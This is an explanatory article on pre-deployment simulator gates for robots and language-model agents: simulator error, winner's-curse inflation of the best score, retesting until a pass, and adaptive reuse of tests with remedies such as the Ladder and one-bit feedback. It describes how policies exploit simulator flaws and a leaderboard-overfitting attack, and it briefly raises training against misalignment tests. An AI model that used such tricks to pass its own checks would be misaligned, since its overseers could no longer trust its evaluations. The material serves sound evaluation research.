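# Tuning policies to pass a pre-deployment simulator

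## What a simulator gate is and how it can be wrong

Developers of robots, self-driving cars and language-model agents often test a changed policy in a simulator before they release it. A policy is the decision rule that maps what the system observes to what it does, such as camera images to motor commands or a customer's message to a reply. The simulator stands in for the real environment, and can be a physics engine, a neural network that predicts the next video frame, or a second language model that plays the customer. A gate is the rule that turns the simulated results into a decision, for example "accept the new version if it succeeds in at least 82% of its runs".

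Real trials take time and money, and a bad controller can break things or hurt people. Simulated trials are quick and inexpensive enough to repeat after every edit, but they test the controller only in a model of the real system. *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (Muratore, Ramos and colleagues, 2021) traces this worry to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who in 1992 was already discussing controllers that overfit to effects that exist only in simulation. The paper adds that a simulator remains an approximation even when engineers have measured its parameters very accurately.

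The same problem occurs in several settings. Robots, including self-driving cars, practise in physics engines or in learned models of their surroundings. Coding agents, language models that write, run and repair programs, now write robot code and test it in simulated scenes. Language models that talk to people face simulated customers or replayed conversations.

### The release loop

Someone proposes a change to a policy, such as new network weights or a retuned braking rule. The developers run the changed policy in the simulator for a number of episodes, called rollouts, each of which proceeds step by step from a starting situation to success, failure or a time limit. A judge scores each rollout. Often the judge is a few lines of code that read the simulator's internal state, for example to check whether a box is inside a bin. Sometimes it is a model that scores images of the outcome. The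 gate compares the average score with a fixed threshold or with the score of the policy now in service. If the change passes, it goes into use or on to a more expensive check. If it fails, its author looks at what went wrong, revises it and submits it again.

*When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the loop with a coding agent whose simulated robot must put a moka pot on a stove. The gripper closes but misses the pot. The agent finds that its program aimed at the centre of the pot, changes the target to the handle, reruns the program from fifty starting positions, and saves the fix in a library that other agents will read. The example is a composite, but existing systems already carry out each step.

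In a large company the simulator gate is one check among several. *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes how Waymo, the robotaxi company, handles a driving fault. An automated critic flags the fault in road data, engineers generate examples of better behaviour for training, and the improved driver must pass tests in simulation before a separate safety review decides on release. *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (Favarò, Schnelle and colleagues, 2025) describes that review, which applies twelve criteria and draws on closed-course and public-road tests as well as simulation. Data from the road later confirm or correct the estimates. *Physical AI* (2026) sketches a similar sequence for a fleet of robots that handle vials. Replayed data, simulation and hardware checks come first, followed by supervised trials on a few machines while the others keep the old release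 for comparison. It warns that an improved fleet average can hide a regression on one version of the gripper.

A gate can also work without a simulator. In *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment* (2026), the system tries out a new robot policy during deployment, with the old policy ready to take over. It reverts to the old policy if the new one misses its requirements or has lost a skill that an earlier update added. This avoids the simulator's errors, but it means running unproven policies on real robots.

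### Simulated value, real value and simulator error

Every policy has two expected scores. Its simulated value is the average it would reach over endlessly many simulated episodes, and its real value is the same average in the real environment. The difference is the simulator error:

simulator error of a policy = its simulated value − its real value

A positive error means that the simulator overestimates the policy's performance. The error depends on both the policy and the simulator, so the same simulator can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another.

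So both numbers have to come from the same policy on the same task. *Autonomous Trail Racing with a Bicycle Robot* (2026) follows this rule. Its racing policy averaged 9.8 metres per second in simulation, but a different policy rode the real trail at 3.0 to 3.8, so the difference does not measure the simulator's error. One policy rode the same course in simulation and in reality, and it succeeded in 99% of simulated runs and 8 of 10 real ones.

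Muratore and colleagues list several sources of simulator error, including physical effects that the simulator omits, parameters that engineers estimate badly, and the approximation involved in computing continuous motion in discrete steps. For example, simulators often underestimate friction, and a policy trained in such a simulator may send motor commands too weak to get the real robot moving.

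A simulator's success check can also be wrong. Li and colleagues describe an audit of seven simulated benchmarks that found 22 bugs, including a success check that counted a bottle knocked off the table as placed in a bin. After the auditors' corrections, one method's success rate on part of a benchmark rose from 0.4% to 53.2%, and the method moved from last place to first.

A simulator can also be wrong about timing. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested smart-home agents that switch lights. All 240 light trials passed in the simulator, but a camera in the real room recorded 42 failures, each lasting less than a second. In a pilot, an agent switched a lamp off and checked it a tenth of a second later. The simulator counted the lamp as off, but the camera showed it still lit, and it went dark a moment later. The paper calls a simulated pass that fails in reality a "false clearance".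 These 42 failures are irrelevant to someone who wants the lights off by bedtime, but serious for an agent that acts on the result at once.

A language model playing a customer can be wrong by being more cooperative than real customers are. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 31 simulated customers with 451 people who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks. The same agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% with simulated customers, who were polite, volunteered their details at the start and seldom pushed back. A few specialised simulators gave success rates below the human one, which the researchers attributed to the simulators' difficulty following instructions. *UserProxyBench* (2026) also found that scores depend on the simulated user, though it had no human baseline. An unchanged agent's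 mean score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 as the experimenters swapped simulated users.

### Sampling noise and systematic error

A test score can mislead for two unrelated reasons, which a hypothetical warehouse robot helps distinguish. The robot's simulator gives the floor too much grip, and a policy must complete 82% of its simulated deliveries to pass the gate. Policy A brakes early, so the grip hardly matters, and it completes 80% of its deliveries both in simulation and on the real floor. Policy B brakes late. It completes 85% in simulation, where it stops in time, but 70% on the real floor, where it slides.

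| | Simulated value | Real value | Simulator error | Gate at 82% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 80% | 80% | 0 points | blocks it |
| Policy B | 85% | 70% | 15 points | passes it |

The developers can only estimate these values from a finite number of episodes. If a policy's true success rate is *p* and they run *n* independent episodes, the typical size of the estimate's error (the standard error) is the square root of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. For both policies, that is about 4 percentage points with 100 episodes and about 0.4 with 10,000. The developers can reduce this sampling noise by using more computing time to run more episodes.

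B's 15 points are a systematic error. They come from the floor, which is the same in every simulated episode, so running more episodes doesn't reduce them. More testing makes this gate worse, because it makes the wrong decision more consistent. With 100 episodes, A passes by luck a little over a third of the time, and B fails by luck about one time in six. With 10,000, A practically never passes and B practically always does.

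Noise and bias need different remedies. *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (2026) sorts most earlier work on evaluation into variance reduction, which reduces the noise, and bias correction, which tries to model and remove the discrepancy between simulator and reality. Correcting the warehouse simulator requires information from outside it, such as a friction measurement or some real deliveries by B. Li and colleagues point out that rerunning a deterministic simulation from the same random seeds reproduces the same rollouts. This adds no new sample, so it reduces neither noise nor bias.

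Real trials also have sampling noise, usually more than simulated trials, because there are fewer of them. The bicycle robot's 8 successes in 10 are compatible with a real success rate anywhere from about 50% to 94%, so its simulator error might be anywhere from 5 points to nearly 50. Li and colleagues cite somewhat firmer evidence from a system that rebuilds real tasks in simulation and develops its programs there. Those programs succeeded in 72 of 80 simulated trials and 62 of 80 real ones. The gap of 12.5 points is about twice its standard error, so it is probably real but still poorly measured. Li and colleagues write that whether a simulated pass transfers to the robot is "rarely measured".

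### Useful gates with imperfect simulators

None of this makes an inaccurate simulator worthless. Suppose the gate accepts whichever of two policies scores higher. Then

simulated lead of B over A = real lead of B over A + (error of B − error of A)

and only the difference between the two errors can do harm. In the warehouse B really trails by 10 points, its error exceeds A's by 15, and it comes out 5 ahead. Had the slippery floor cost both policies 15 points, the comparison would have been right. *Network World Models as Environments for Algorithm Design on Complex Systems* (2026) reports a harmless error of this sort. A learned model of a power grid overcounts by about 3% relative to the simulator that served as its reference, and the search for better algorithms tolerates this because every candidate's score shifts equally.

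Simulator errors are rarely so even. In *SO-101 Bench*, Hickok (2026) ran five policies for a cheap robot arm on the same 45 table layouts, once in a simulated copy of the setup and once on the physical arm.

| Policy | Simulated successes (of 45) | Real successes (of 45) | Measured simulator error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language-model agent that hands grasping to Galaxea 0.5 | 38 | 29 | 20 points |
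| Galaxea 0.5 | 30 | 24 | 13 points |
| GR00T N1.7 | 25 | 11 | 31 points |
| π0.5 | 22 | 8 | 31 points |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 11 | 7 | 9 points |

The simulator overestimated every policy's success rate, by very different amounts. One cause, similar to the warehouse floor, was that the real plastic bin weighed far less than the simulated one, so the arm kept knocking it out of place. But the five policies ranked in the same order in simulation and in reality. A gate that picked the better of any two policies would have matched the real results every time, while a gate that required 50% success would have passed GR00T N1.7, which succeeded 24% of the time on the real arm. Five policies and 45 layouts are thin evidence, and Hickok treats the result as support for the ranking only, with simulated success rates as upper bounds.

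A simulator can also catch plain mistakes. Li and colleagues mention a loop for industrial robot programs in which the vendor's simulator exposed unreachable targets and a wrong release height for a suction gripper, which checks of the code alone had missed. A simulator's usefulness depends on what is being tested. Song, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed engineers from nine driving companies for *In the Driver's Seat*. The engineers thought that a simulator adequate for testing a car's planning may be unfit for testing its perception, where reflections, shadows and sensor quirks determine the result.

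### Three strengths of pressure

How much damage the warehouse floor does also depends on how the late-braking policy came to exist.

Choosing among finished candidates applies the mildest pressure. Engineers build several controllers without consulting the simulator and release the one with the best simulated score. A controller that brakes late can win only if someone happened to build one. Hickok's comparison was close to this. The four learned policies imitated recorded demonstrations instead of maximising the simulated success score, and validation episodes were used only to choose among saved versions of each policy. This may partly explain why the ranking held, though the study did not test that.

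Revising candidates after seeing their results fits them more closely to the simulator, including its errors. An engineer notices that braking a little later gained two points, so she tries braking later still. She doesn't mean to exploit the simulated floor and may not know that it is wrong, but she learns from each score about both the simulator's peculiarities and good driving, and her next candidate reflects both. A coding agent that edits and reruns its own program does the same thing faster.

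The strongest pressure comes from training inside the simulator. A learning algorithm repeatedly adjusts the policy to raise the simulated score. Braking later raises the score, so the algorithm delays braking until any further delay would fail even on the simulated floor. Muratore and colleagues describe the learner as free to exploit the simulator, and they credit Koos and colleagues (2010) with the hypothesis that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on badly simulated phenomena. Scoring well by relying on something the simulator gets wrong is called model exploitation.

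The harm from a mistaken judgement therefore depends on how the judge is used. Li and colleagues describe what happens when a judge classifies a failure as a success. If the judge monitors a running robot, the mistake ends one attempt early. If it admits programs to a library, other programs reuse the faulty one. If it supplies the training reward, optimisation can amplify the mistake.

A single product can be subject to all of these pressures. Waymo trains its driver by reinforcement learning in the same simulator that later tests its fixes. This method rewards or penalises the driver's actions. Waymo also derives the driver, the simulator and the critic from one underlying model. An error in that model about braking on wet roads, for example, could in principle affect the training, the test and the verdict. Evidence from real roads is therefore needed to check for such errors, however many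 miles are simulated.

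## Why the best simulated score overstates real performance

Even when developers only choose among finished policies and change none of them, the best simulated score usually overstates real performance. Suppose ten teams each build a delivery policy for the warehouse robot, and the developers release whichever scores highest in the simulator. A high score can come from good driving, but also from a lucky set of episodes or a simulator error in that policy's favour. The top score is usually partly due to luck or error, neither of which will help the robot on the real floor.

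### The winner's error

Each policy's simulated score is its real value plus an error, which combines simulator error and sampling noise. Even if each policy's error would average zero over all the simulators and episodes the developers might have ended up with, the error of the highest-scoring policy tends to be positive.

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Compare the winner with the policy that is really best, which may or may not be the same one. The winner's score is at least as high as the best policy's score, or it would not have won. Its real value is no higher than the best policy's. Therefore

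winner's score − winner's real value ≥ best policy's score − best policy's real value

This inequality holds in every comparison. The right-hand side is the error of one fixed policy, so it averages zero. The left-hand side therefore averages at least zero, and more than zero if chance ever gives another policy the top score. The same reasoning shows that, for noisy estimates in general, the expected maximum is at least the maximum of the expectations, or E[max score] ≥ max E[score].

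Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, a paper on decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of several options and recommends the one with the highest estimate. They built on Harrison and March (1984), who studied the "postdecision surprise" of people who choose this way. In 1971, the petroleum engineers Capen, Clapp and Campbell had described a related effect, the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder for an oil field tends to be the one who overestimated its value most.

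### How large the overstatement is

Suppose every policy has the same real value and the errors are independent and normally distributed. If F(v) is the probability that one score falls below v, the probability that all *n* scores do is F(v) to the power *n*, and the average highest score can be calculated from that. The table applies this result to warehouse policies that all complete 80% of their deliveries, in a simulator that is exactly right, so sampling noise is the only error.

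| Candidates | Winner's average error, in standard deviations | Winner's average score, 100 episodes each | Winner's average score, 10,000 episodes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80.0% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 83.4% | 80.3% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 86.2% | 80.6% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 90.0% | 81.0% |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 93.0% | 81.3% |

If ten mediocre policies are each tested on 100 episodes, the best will usually clear the 82% gate. The overstatement grows slowly as more candidates are tested, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds less than one standard deviation.

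The last column is reassuring only because this simulator is accurate. If its errors varied from policy to policy with a standard deviation of 4 points, the best of 100 policies would score about 10 points too high, even after a million episodes each. Picking the highest score favours policies whose scores are inflated by simulator error, just as it favours those inflated by noise.

Even with an inflated score, the top-scoring policy is still the best choice given the scores if the errors have the same spread for every candidate. But the developers overestimate how well it performs, which matters when they compare it with a fixed threshold or with an old policy whose real performance they know.

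The overstatement is close to its largest when the candidates' real values are equal. When their real values differ, the best candidate wins more often and the overstatement falls, though less quickly than Smith and Winkler first reported. They published a correction after a reader found an error in their simulation (Smith and Winkler, 2007). For three options spaced one standard deviation apart, the winner's average error is 0.54 standard deviations, rather than the 0.22 in the original paper. At a spacing of two standard deviations, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. Ben-Haim's notes, written twelve years later, still reproduce the old numbers.

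Errors also inflate the best score less when all candidates share them. Smith and Winkler imagine two equally good options, with each estimate equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the estimates are independent, at least one is too high three times out of four, and the winner looks better than it is by half that amount on average. If they always err together, the average overstatement is zero. For normal errors with a common correlation ρ, the figures in the table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). Developers can create such correlation by running every policy from the same starting positions with the same random numbers. Muratore and colleagues trace this technique to the early 1950s in their review of randomised simulation.

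Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026), in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, measured how much it helps to test every candidate on the same questions. They chose the best of eight configurations of one language model with a budget of 64 exam questions. When all eight configurations answered the same 64 questions, the winning score exceeded the real accuracy of the best configuration by 3.1 points. When each answered 8 different questions, the excess was 18.9 points. Much of that difference comes from the smaller samples, since a score based on 8 questions is nearly three times as noisy as one based on 64. The shared design also needed eight times as many answers. A robot simulator can generate as many starting positions as needed, but every run takes time, so sharing positions would bring a smaller gain there.

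Public rankings of language models give a rough idea of how large the overstatement is in practice. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) studied a snapshot of SWE-bench Verified in which 173 coding systems had attempted 500 software tasks. They repeatedly drew smaller sets of tasks, picked the winner on each, and measured how far its score there exceeded its score on all 500. After rescaling for the smaller sets, they estimated that the leading score of 79.2% was overstated by 0.9 points. The overstatement would have been nearly 5 points if the systems had been equally good and their errors independent, but most were too weak to compete for first place and all faced the same tasks. Still, 7 of the 13 increases in the top score in 2025 were smaller than 0.9 points. Across 14 benchmarks, the estimates ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. These figures cover only sampling noise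 and don't include any difference between the benchmark and real programming work.

### Shrinking the scores

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat a score as a noisy measurement and combine it with what the developers would have expected without it. Suppose the candidates' real values vary around a mean *m* with standard deviation *s*, and the errors have standard deviation *e*. If both are normally distributed, the expected real value of a policy, given its score, is

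*m* + *h* × (score − *m*), where *h* = *s*²/(*s*² + *e*²)

Suppose the policies' mean score is 80%, with real differences of 3 points and errors of 4 points. Then *h* is 0.36, and a score of 90% shrinks to 83.6%. Selection can't inflate this estimate, because it is already the average real value of policies with that score. Shrinking can also change the ranking if some candidates had shorter tests. A policy that scored 92% on 25 episodes has an error of about 8 points, so its estimate drops to 81.5%, below that of the policy that scored 90%.

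Ben-Haim objects that developers are not given *m* and *s*. They can sometimes estimate both from the scores. The variance of the scores is roughly *s*² + *e*², and the number of episodes determines the noise *e*, so subtracting *e*² from the variance leaves roughly *s*². Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, did this with language models that rewrote their own instructions, four versions at a time. On 16 test questions, the winning versions' average advantage over their batch differed by 5.0 points from their advantage on separate questions. Shrinking reduced the difference to 0.6 points, although estimates of *h* from single runs were imprecise. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, report that a related method reduced bias more than existing methods did in evaluations at Meta.

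The subtraction fails when the simulator overrates one type of policy. Suppose five of the ten warehouse candidates brake early, like policy A, and five brake late, like policy B, which the simulator overrates. The scores cluster around 80% and 85%, and the developers cannot tell from the scores that the higher cluster is an artefact of the floor. With few episodes, shrinking pulls both clusters towards 82.5% but does not change their order. With many episodes, *e* approaches zero, *h* approaches one, and the correction vanishes, but the late brakers' 15-point error remains. A useful correction would have to treat late brakers separately, and the developers could learn its size only from real deliveries.

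Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show that the best predicted score can greatly overstate real performance even with unlimited data. In their example, an outcome rises steadily as one setting goes from 0 to 0.99, then drops to zero at 1. An analyst fits a straight line, which is accurate over almost the whole range, with a typical error of about 6% of the maximum. But the line is highest at 1, so the optimiser chooses that setting, where the predicted outcome is 99.5% of the maximum and the real outcome is zero. Judging the choice with a second line fitted to fresh data doesn't help, because that line has the same error at 1.

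They also built an artificial version of a real problem, assigning refugees to cities so that more of them find work. In this version, no assignment could beat a random one, yet the standard method, which evaluates assignments with a model fitted to past data, still reported gains of around 60%. Published estimates for real refugee programmes, made with such methods, range from 22% to 75%. A reported gain of that size is therefore compatible with no gain at all, though this doesn't prove those programmes useless.

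### Simulation optimisation bias and the optimality gap

Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, brought this reasoning into robot learning, from earlier work on optimisation under uncertainty. They don't assume a single simulator. Friction, masses and delays are uncertain, so they describe a whole distribution of simulators and draw *n* of them at random. Let J(θ) be the average score of policy θ over the whole distribution, and Ĵₙ(θ) its average over the *n* simulators drawn. The simulation optimisation bias is

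bias = E[max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ)] − max over θ of J(θ) ≥ 0

This is the expected maximum minus the maximum expectation again, with policies as the candidates and the draw of simulators as the source of luck. The second quantity, the optimality gap, measures how much a particular policy θᶜ loses against the best possible one:

G(θᶜ) = max over θ of J(θ) − J(θᶜ) ≥ 0

If developers choose the policy that scores best on their *n* simulators, they should expect its score to exceed its average over the distribution by the bias plus the policy's optimality gap. This excess is their disappointment. When all policies are equally good, the optimality gap is zero and the disappointment is all bias.

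Neither quantity is directly computable, because both involve the best policy over infinitely many simulators. But the gap has an estimate that errs on the pessimistic side:

Ĝₙ(θᶜ) = max over θ of Ĵₙ(θ) − Ĵₙ(θᶜ)

If a policy was chosen without using these *n* simulators, the estimate exceeds the true gap on average by exactly the simulation optimisation bias. Drawing more simulators reduces this bias.

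To obtain the estimate, Muratore and colleagues first train a candidate policy on one set of simulators. They then draw several fresh sets and train a reference policy on each, starting from the candidate. They run both policies in the simulators the reference was trained on, with the same random seeds, and record how much lower the candidate scores. This comparison favors the reference, which makes the estimate pessimistic. If the candidate still scores close to the reference, it has learned little that is specific to its own training set. Training stops if an upper confidence bound on the average shortfall is below a chosen limit. Otherwise the procedure starts again with more simulators. One weakness is that the learning algorithm may not find a good reference, in which case the estimate understates the gap.

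The researchers tested the resulting policies on two machines, a plate that tilts to keep a ball at its centre and a cart that balances a pole. For comparison, they used a standard algorithm to train policies in a single simulator set to the manufacturer's values. Those policies solved both tasks in simulation, but on the real machines they failed in 38 of 40 trials with the ball and all 10 with the pole. Policies trained on varied simulators succeeded in most cases. These results are good evidence against relying on one simulator, but weaker evidence for the gap estimate, because a rival method that varied the simulators without estimating any gap also worked on the real machines.

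The method also assumes that reality lies within the distribution of simulators, which the researchers say nobody can guarantee for a physical machine. If every simulated warehouse floor has too much grip, a policy that brakes late can show a gap of zero and still slide on the real floor. Domain randomisation, which varies the simulator, protects only against variations that someone thought to include.

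### Discarding failures and training against the test

A gate that reports only pass or fail also selects for errors that favor the candidate, even when there is only one candidate. Hu and Tang consider a change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the test's noise. The changed system beats the old version in about 16% of tests, and in those tests its performance is overstated by an average of 1.53 standard deviations. If that standard deviation is 4 points, a warehouse policy that is really 4 points worse than the old one would look about 2 points better on average when it passes.

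How strongly a pass indicates a good policy depends on the mix of candidates and on what happens to those that fail. Suppose 10% of candidate policies are good, and a test passes 90% of the good ones and fails 90% of the bad ones. Out of 100 candidates, 9 good and 9 bad ones pass. If the developers discard every failure and draw a new candidate until one passes, the policy they release has a 50% chance of being good. On average, they will test between five and six candidates.

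Now suppose the developers instead train against the test by adding a penalty for failing it, and that every bad policy that fails is a small adjustment away from a bad policy that passes. If the warehouse test includes one slippery ramp, for example, training could teach a late-braking policy to brake early only on that ramp. Bad policies that used to fail would then pass, and the share of good policies among those that pass would probably stay near the original 10%. That share could rise, though, if the penalty also steers training towards policies that brake early everywhere. Developers face the same choice about whether to train against tests for misalignment, which means that an AI system pursues aims its developers didn't intend.

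The 50% figure depends on generous assumptions. If only 1% of candidate policies are good, and good ones are twice as likely to pass as bad ones, discarding the failures raises the share of good policies to just 2%. Requiring candidates to pass five such tests would raise it to about 24%, but only if the tests' mistakes were independent, and five checks run in the same simulator share its flaws.

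The candidates may not be independent either. "10% are good" could mean that each idea has its own 10% chance of working, or that there is a 10% chance that all the ideas work and a 90% chance that none does. In the second case, drawing until something passes still leaves a 10% chance that the released policy is good, because even a bad candidate will pass eventually. Each failure also lowers the probability that any candidate in the set is good. If the first candidate passes, it is good with probability 50%. If the first pass comes after one failure, that probability is 10%, and after two failures it is about 1%. Real candidates usually fall between the two cases, since one team tends to build them from the same data and beliefs.

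There is also a serious case for some training on imperfect tests. In the form of odds,

odds that a passing policy is good = odds that any candidate is good × (pass rate of good policies ÷ pass rate of bad ones)

Training against the test usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it can raise the prior odds that a policy is good. In the example, the prior odds are 1:9 and the ratio is 9, so a policy that passes has even odds of being good. If training made every policy pass, the test would carry no information, but a passing policy would still be more likely to be good than in the example if training had raised the share of good policies above 50%. If the ratio only fell to 3, a share above 25% would be enough. Developers who can afford only one expensive training run have another reason to train against the test, because they can't keep discarding policies that fail. A test may also be harder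 to cheat early in training, before the policy is capable enough to pass it in the wrong way.

"Never train on the test" is too strong as a rule. If it always held, robot learning in simulation would be pointless, since the simulated score is both the training signal and, often, the test. By the formula, training on the test is better when the simulator is accurate enough that the easiest way to pass is to be good, and keeping the test out of training is better when a simple trick would pass just as well. Developers often don't know which case applies. They can use the test on experimental runs they never intend to release, to find out which training methods produce good policies, and keep it out of the final candidate's training.

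### Retesting until a pass

Discarding policies that fail works only if they can't be resubmitted. Suppose a bad policy has a 10% chance of passing, and its author resubmits it unchanged, with fresh random episodes each time. The chance that it passes at least once in *k* independent tries is 1 − 0.9ᵏ, which is 27% for three tries and 52% for seven. Good policies gain little from extra tries because most pass the first time. If every candidate in the earlier example may try seven times, the share of good policies among those that pass falls from 50% to about 18%.

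A developer can inflate a simulated score without acting in bad faith, by blaming a failure on an unlucky seed, rerunning the test and moving on when it passes. With 100 episodes per run, the early-braking policy A passes the 82% gate a little over a third of the time, but if it has three tries, it passes at least once nearly three-quarters of the time. Scoring all 300 episodes together, instead of taking the best run of 100, lowers its chance of passing to about one in five.

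Pooling works because the policy is the same each time and only the noise changes. It fails when the author alters the policy slightly between tries. Each version has its own simulator error, so the author may eventually find one that the simulator overrates, and running more episodes will only confirm its inflated score. If the author also uses each failure to decide what to alter, the search for such a version is no longer random.

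## Reusing the same test to accept many changes

Suppose the warehouse developers test every version of the policy on the same 100 simulated deliveries. One version completes 81 and fails the 82% gate. Its developer makes the robot take wider turns, and the new version completes 83. Wider turns may be better in general, or they may help only on two of these deliveries, where a pallet stands close to a corner. The developer can't tell which, so she keeps the wider turns and builds the next version on them. After fifty rounds, the policy contains many such changes, and some of them help only on these 100 deliveries.

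Adaptive reuse means using a test again after its earlier results have influenced the candidates. The policy's author learns a little about the particular deliveries in the test from each verdict and uses it to design her next candidate. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, distinguish adaptive reuse from the winner's inflated score and repeated testing, both of which would cause wrong acceptances even with fresh deliveries in every round. Statisticians have standard corrections for those two causes, but they assume that nobody used the test cases to design the candidates.

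### How a fixed test loses its guarantee

If the developers choose all their candidates before they see any result, Hoeffding's inequality limits how misleading the scores can be. Let *k* candidates run on the same *n* test cases, with a score between 0 and 1 on each case. The probability that any candidate's average differs by more than ε from its average over endlessly many fresh cases is at most

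2*k* × exp(−2ε²*n*)

With 5,000 cases and one candidate, the score is within 1.9 points of its long-run average with 95% probability. With 50 candidates, all 50 scores are within 2.8 points of their long-run averages with the same probability. The margin grows slowly because it is proportional to the square root of the logarithm of a multiple of *k*, the number of candidates.

The calculation treats the test cases as a random sample independent of the candidates. Hardt (2017) explains in *Climbing a shaky ladder* that feedback destroys this independence, so the usual margins no longer hold.

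*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how bad this can get by describing an attack on a prediction contest. Kaggle, a company that hosts such contests, publishes a running leaderboard based on part of the hidden answers and keeps the rest for the final ranking. A participant who knows nothing about the problem submits random lists of yes-or-no answers, keeps every list that scores at least 50%, and then submits a majority vote of the lists she kept. Those lists match the leaderboard's answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote combines their slight advantages. With 4,000 answers on the leaderboard and 1,000 random lists, the vote should score about 61% on the leaderboard, but it still scores 50% on the answers Kaggle kept back.

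The inflation in this attack grows in proportion to √(*k*/*n*), much faster than the margin for candidates chosen in advance. A robot's developers can't control its result on each test delivery the way the attacker controls each answer, so tuning in good faith should inflate the score less. But they can no longer use Hoeffding's inequality to bound that inflation.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is to give less feedback. Their algorithm, the Ladder, records the best score so far and uses a fixed step, such as one point. When a submission beats the best score by more than one step, the host announces the new score, rounded to the nearest step, and it becomes the score to beat. Otherwise the host repeats the old best score, so a participant whose change gained half a point learns only that it didn't gain more than a point.

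This works because the best score can't rise very often. With one-point steps on a scale of 100, it can rise about 100 times at most, however many submissions arrive. Anyone who knows when it rose, and to what value, can reconstruct all the feedback that the participant received. For a step η (as a fraction of the scale) and *t* submissions, Blum and Hardt need at most

*B* = (1/η + 2) × log₂(4*t*/η)

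bits to write this down. The participant can therefore reach at most 2 to the power *B* different candidates, and Hoeffding's inequality can cover all of them together. With a well-chosen step, the error in the best score is at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3). The number of submissions again enters only through a logarithm.

The guarantee is numerically weak. With 4,000 answers and 1,000 submissions, it allows an error of more than 20 points even at the best step size. Hardt later improved the bound's rate from 1/*n*^(1/3) to 1/*n*^0.4 by adding random noise to the comparisons and the announced scores.

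The Ladder does better in practice than in the worst case. Blum and Hardt built a version that sets its step size from the statistical uncertainty of each comparison, and their attack inflated its scores only slightly. When they reran 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle contest on photo quality, the Ladder's rankings were almost the same as Kaggle's. The reduced feedback did no harm there, but the contest had shown little overfitting, so it couldn't demonstrate a benefit. However, *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder's leaderboard overfits severely when the test is small, and Hardt designed an attack that biases the original Ladder but not his noisy version.

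### One bit of feedback and the counting bound

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, study AI agents that do machine-learning research. An agent edits training code, trains a model and submits it, and a program scores the model on a validation set, the examples used to judge candidates during development. The agent receives only one bit of feedback, which is whether the model beat the best one so far.

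Suppose the agent may submit 50 models and must stop after seven improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to beat. By the third improvement, the agent has learned from the validation set only which submissions were improvements. The first submission was one of them and the other two were among the remaining 49, so there are at most 49 × 48 / 2 = 1,176 possible histories.

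We could give the agent each of these histories as made-up feedback, without consulting the validation set. If its training data and random choices stay the same, each history leads it to one model. This produces a list of at most 1,176 models that doesn't depend on the validation set. The agent's real third improvement must be on that list, because its real feedback was one of the histories. Hoeffding's inequality applies to every model on the list, as it does to candidates chosen in advance.

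In general, the number of histories at the *j*-th improvement is at most *N*ⱼ, the number of ways to choose *j* − 1 submissions out of 49. The margin is

εⱼ = √( ln(2*N*ⱼ/δⱼ) / (2*n*) )

where δⱼ is the permitted probability of error at that improvement. Bertran and colleagues divide a total of 5% equally among the seven improvements. With 5,000 validation examples, this gives the following margins.

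| Improvement | Possible histories | Margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 2.4 |
| 2nd | 49 | 3.1 |
| 3rd | 1,176 | 3.6 |
| 4th | 18,424 | 3.9 |
| 5th | 211,876 | 4.2 |
| 6th | 1,906,884 | 4.5 |
| 7th | 13,983,816 | 4.7 |

The number of histories grows by a factor of 14 million, but the margin only doubles, again because of the logarithm. The same counting is useless if the agent sees exact scores, because each score on 5,000 yes-or-no examples has 5,001 possible values, and by the fiftieth model the margin would be about 20 points.

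The researchers must set both limits, 50 submissions and seven improvements, before the run begins. The bound then holds for any agent, as long as those bits are its only source of information about the validation set. This condition is hard for a simulator gate to meet, because the developer of a failed policy usually watches what went wrong, and a recording of one failed delivery contains far more than one bit. To keep the guarantee, developers would need one set of episodes for debugging and a separate set that returns only "accepted" or "rejected".

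Sun and colleagues built a gate on this principle. Authors may study the development data freely, but they learn only the gate's decisions from the evaluation set. The gate divides its permitted error among all possible decision histories, so it requires stronger evidence as rounds and acceptances add up. Late in a long run, it will therefore reject small but real improvements.

### Research agents on eight datasets

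Bertran and colleagues also measured how much agents overfit. They gave agents based on Claude Opus tasks on eight datasets, including predicting incomes from census data, classifying images, modelling language and generating pictures. The agents had neutral instructions to try a range of approaches and choose between them using the metric. In this part of the study the agents saw exact scores, and some ran for several hundred rounds. The researchers then checked the models on a separate set of examples that no agent could see.

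The validation and held-out scores stayed close on all eight datasets, even though exact scores come with no useful guarantee. Agents that received only one bit per model did as well or slightly better on the held-out examples. On the five classification datasets, where the counting bound applies, the one-bit agents' final validation and held-out scores differed by at most 1.9 points, well within the margins.

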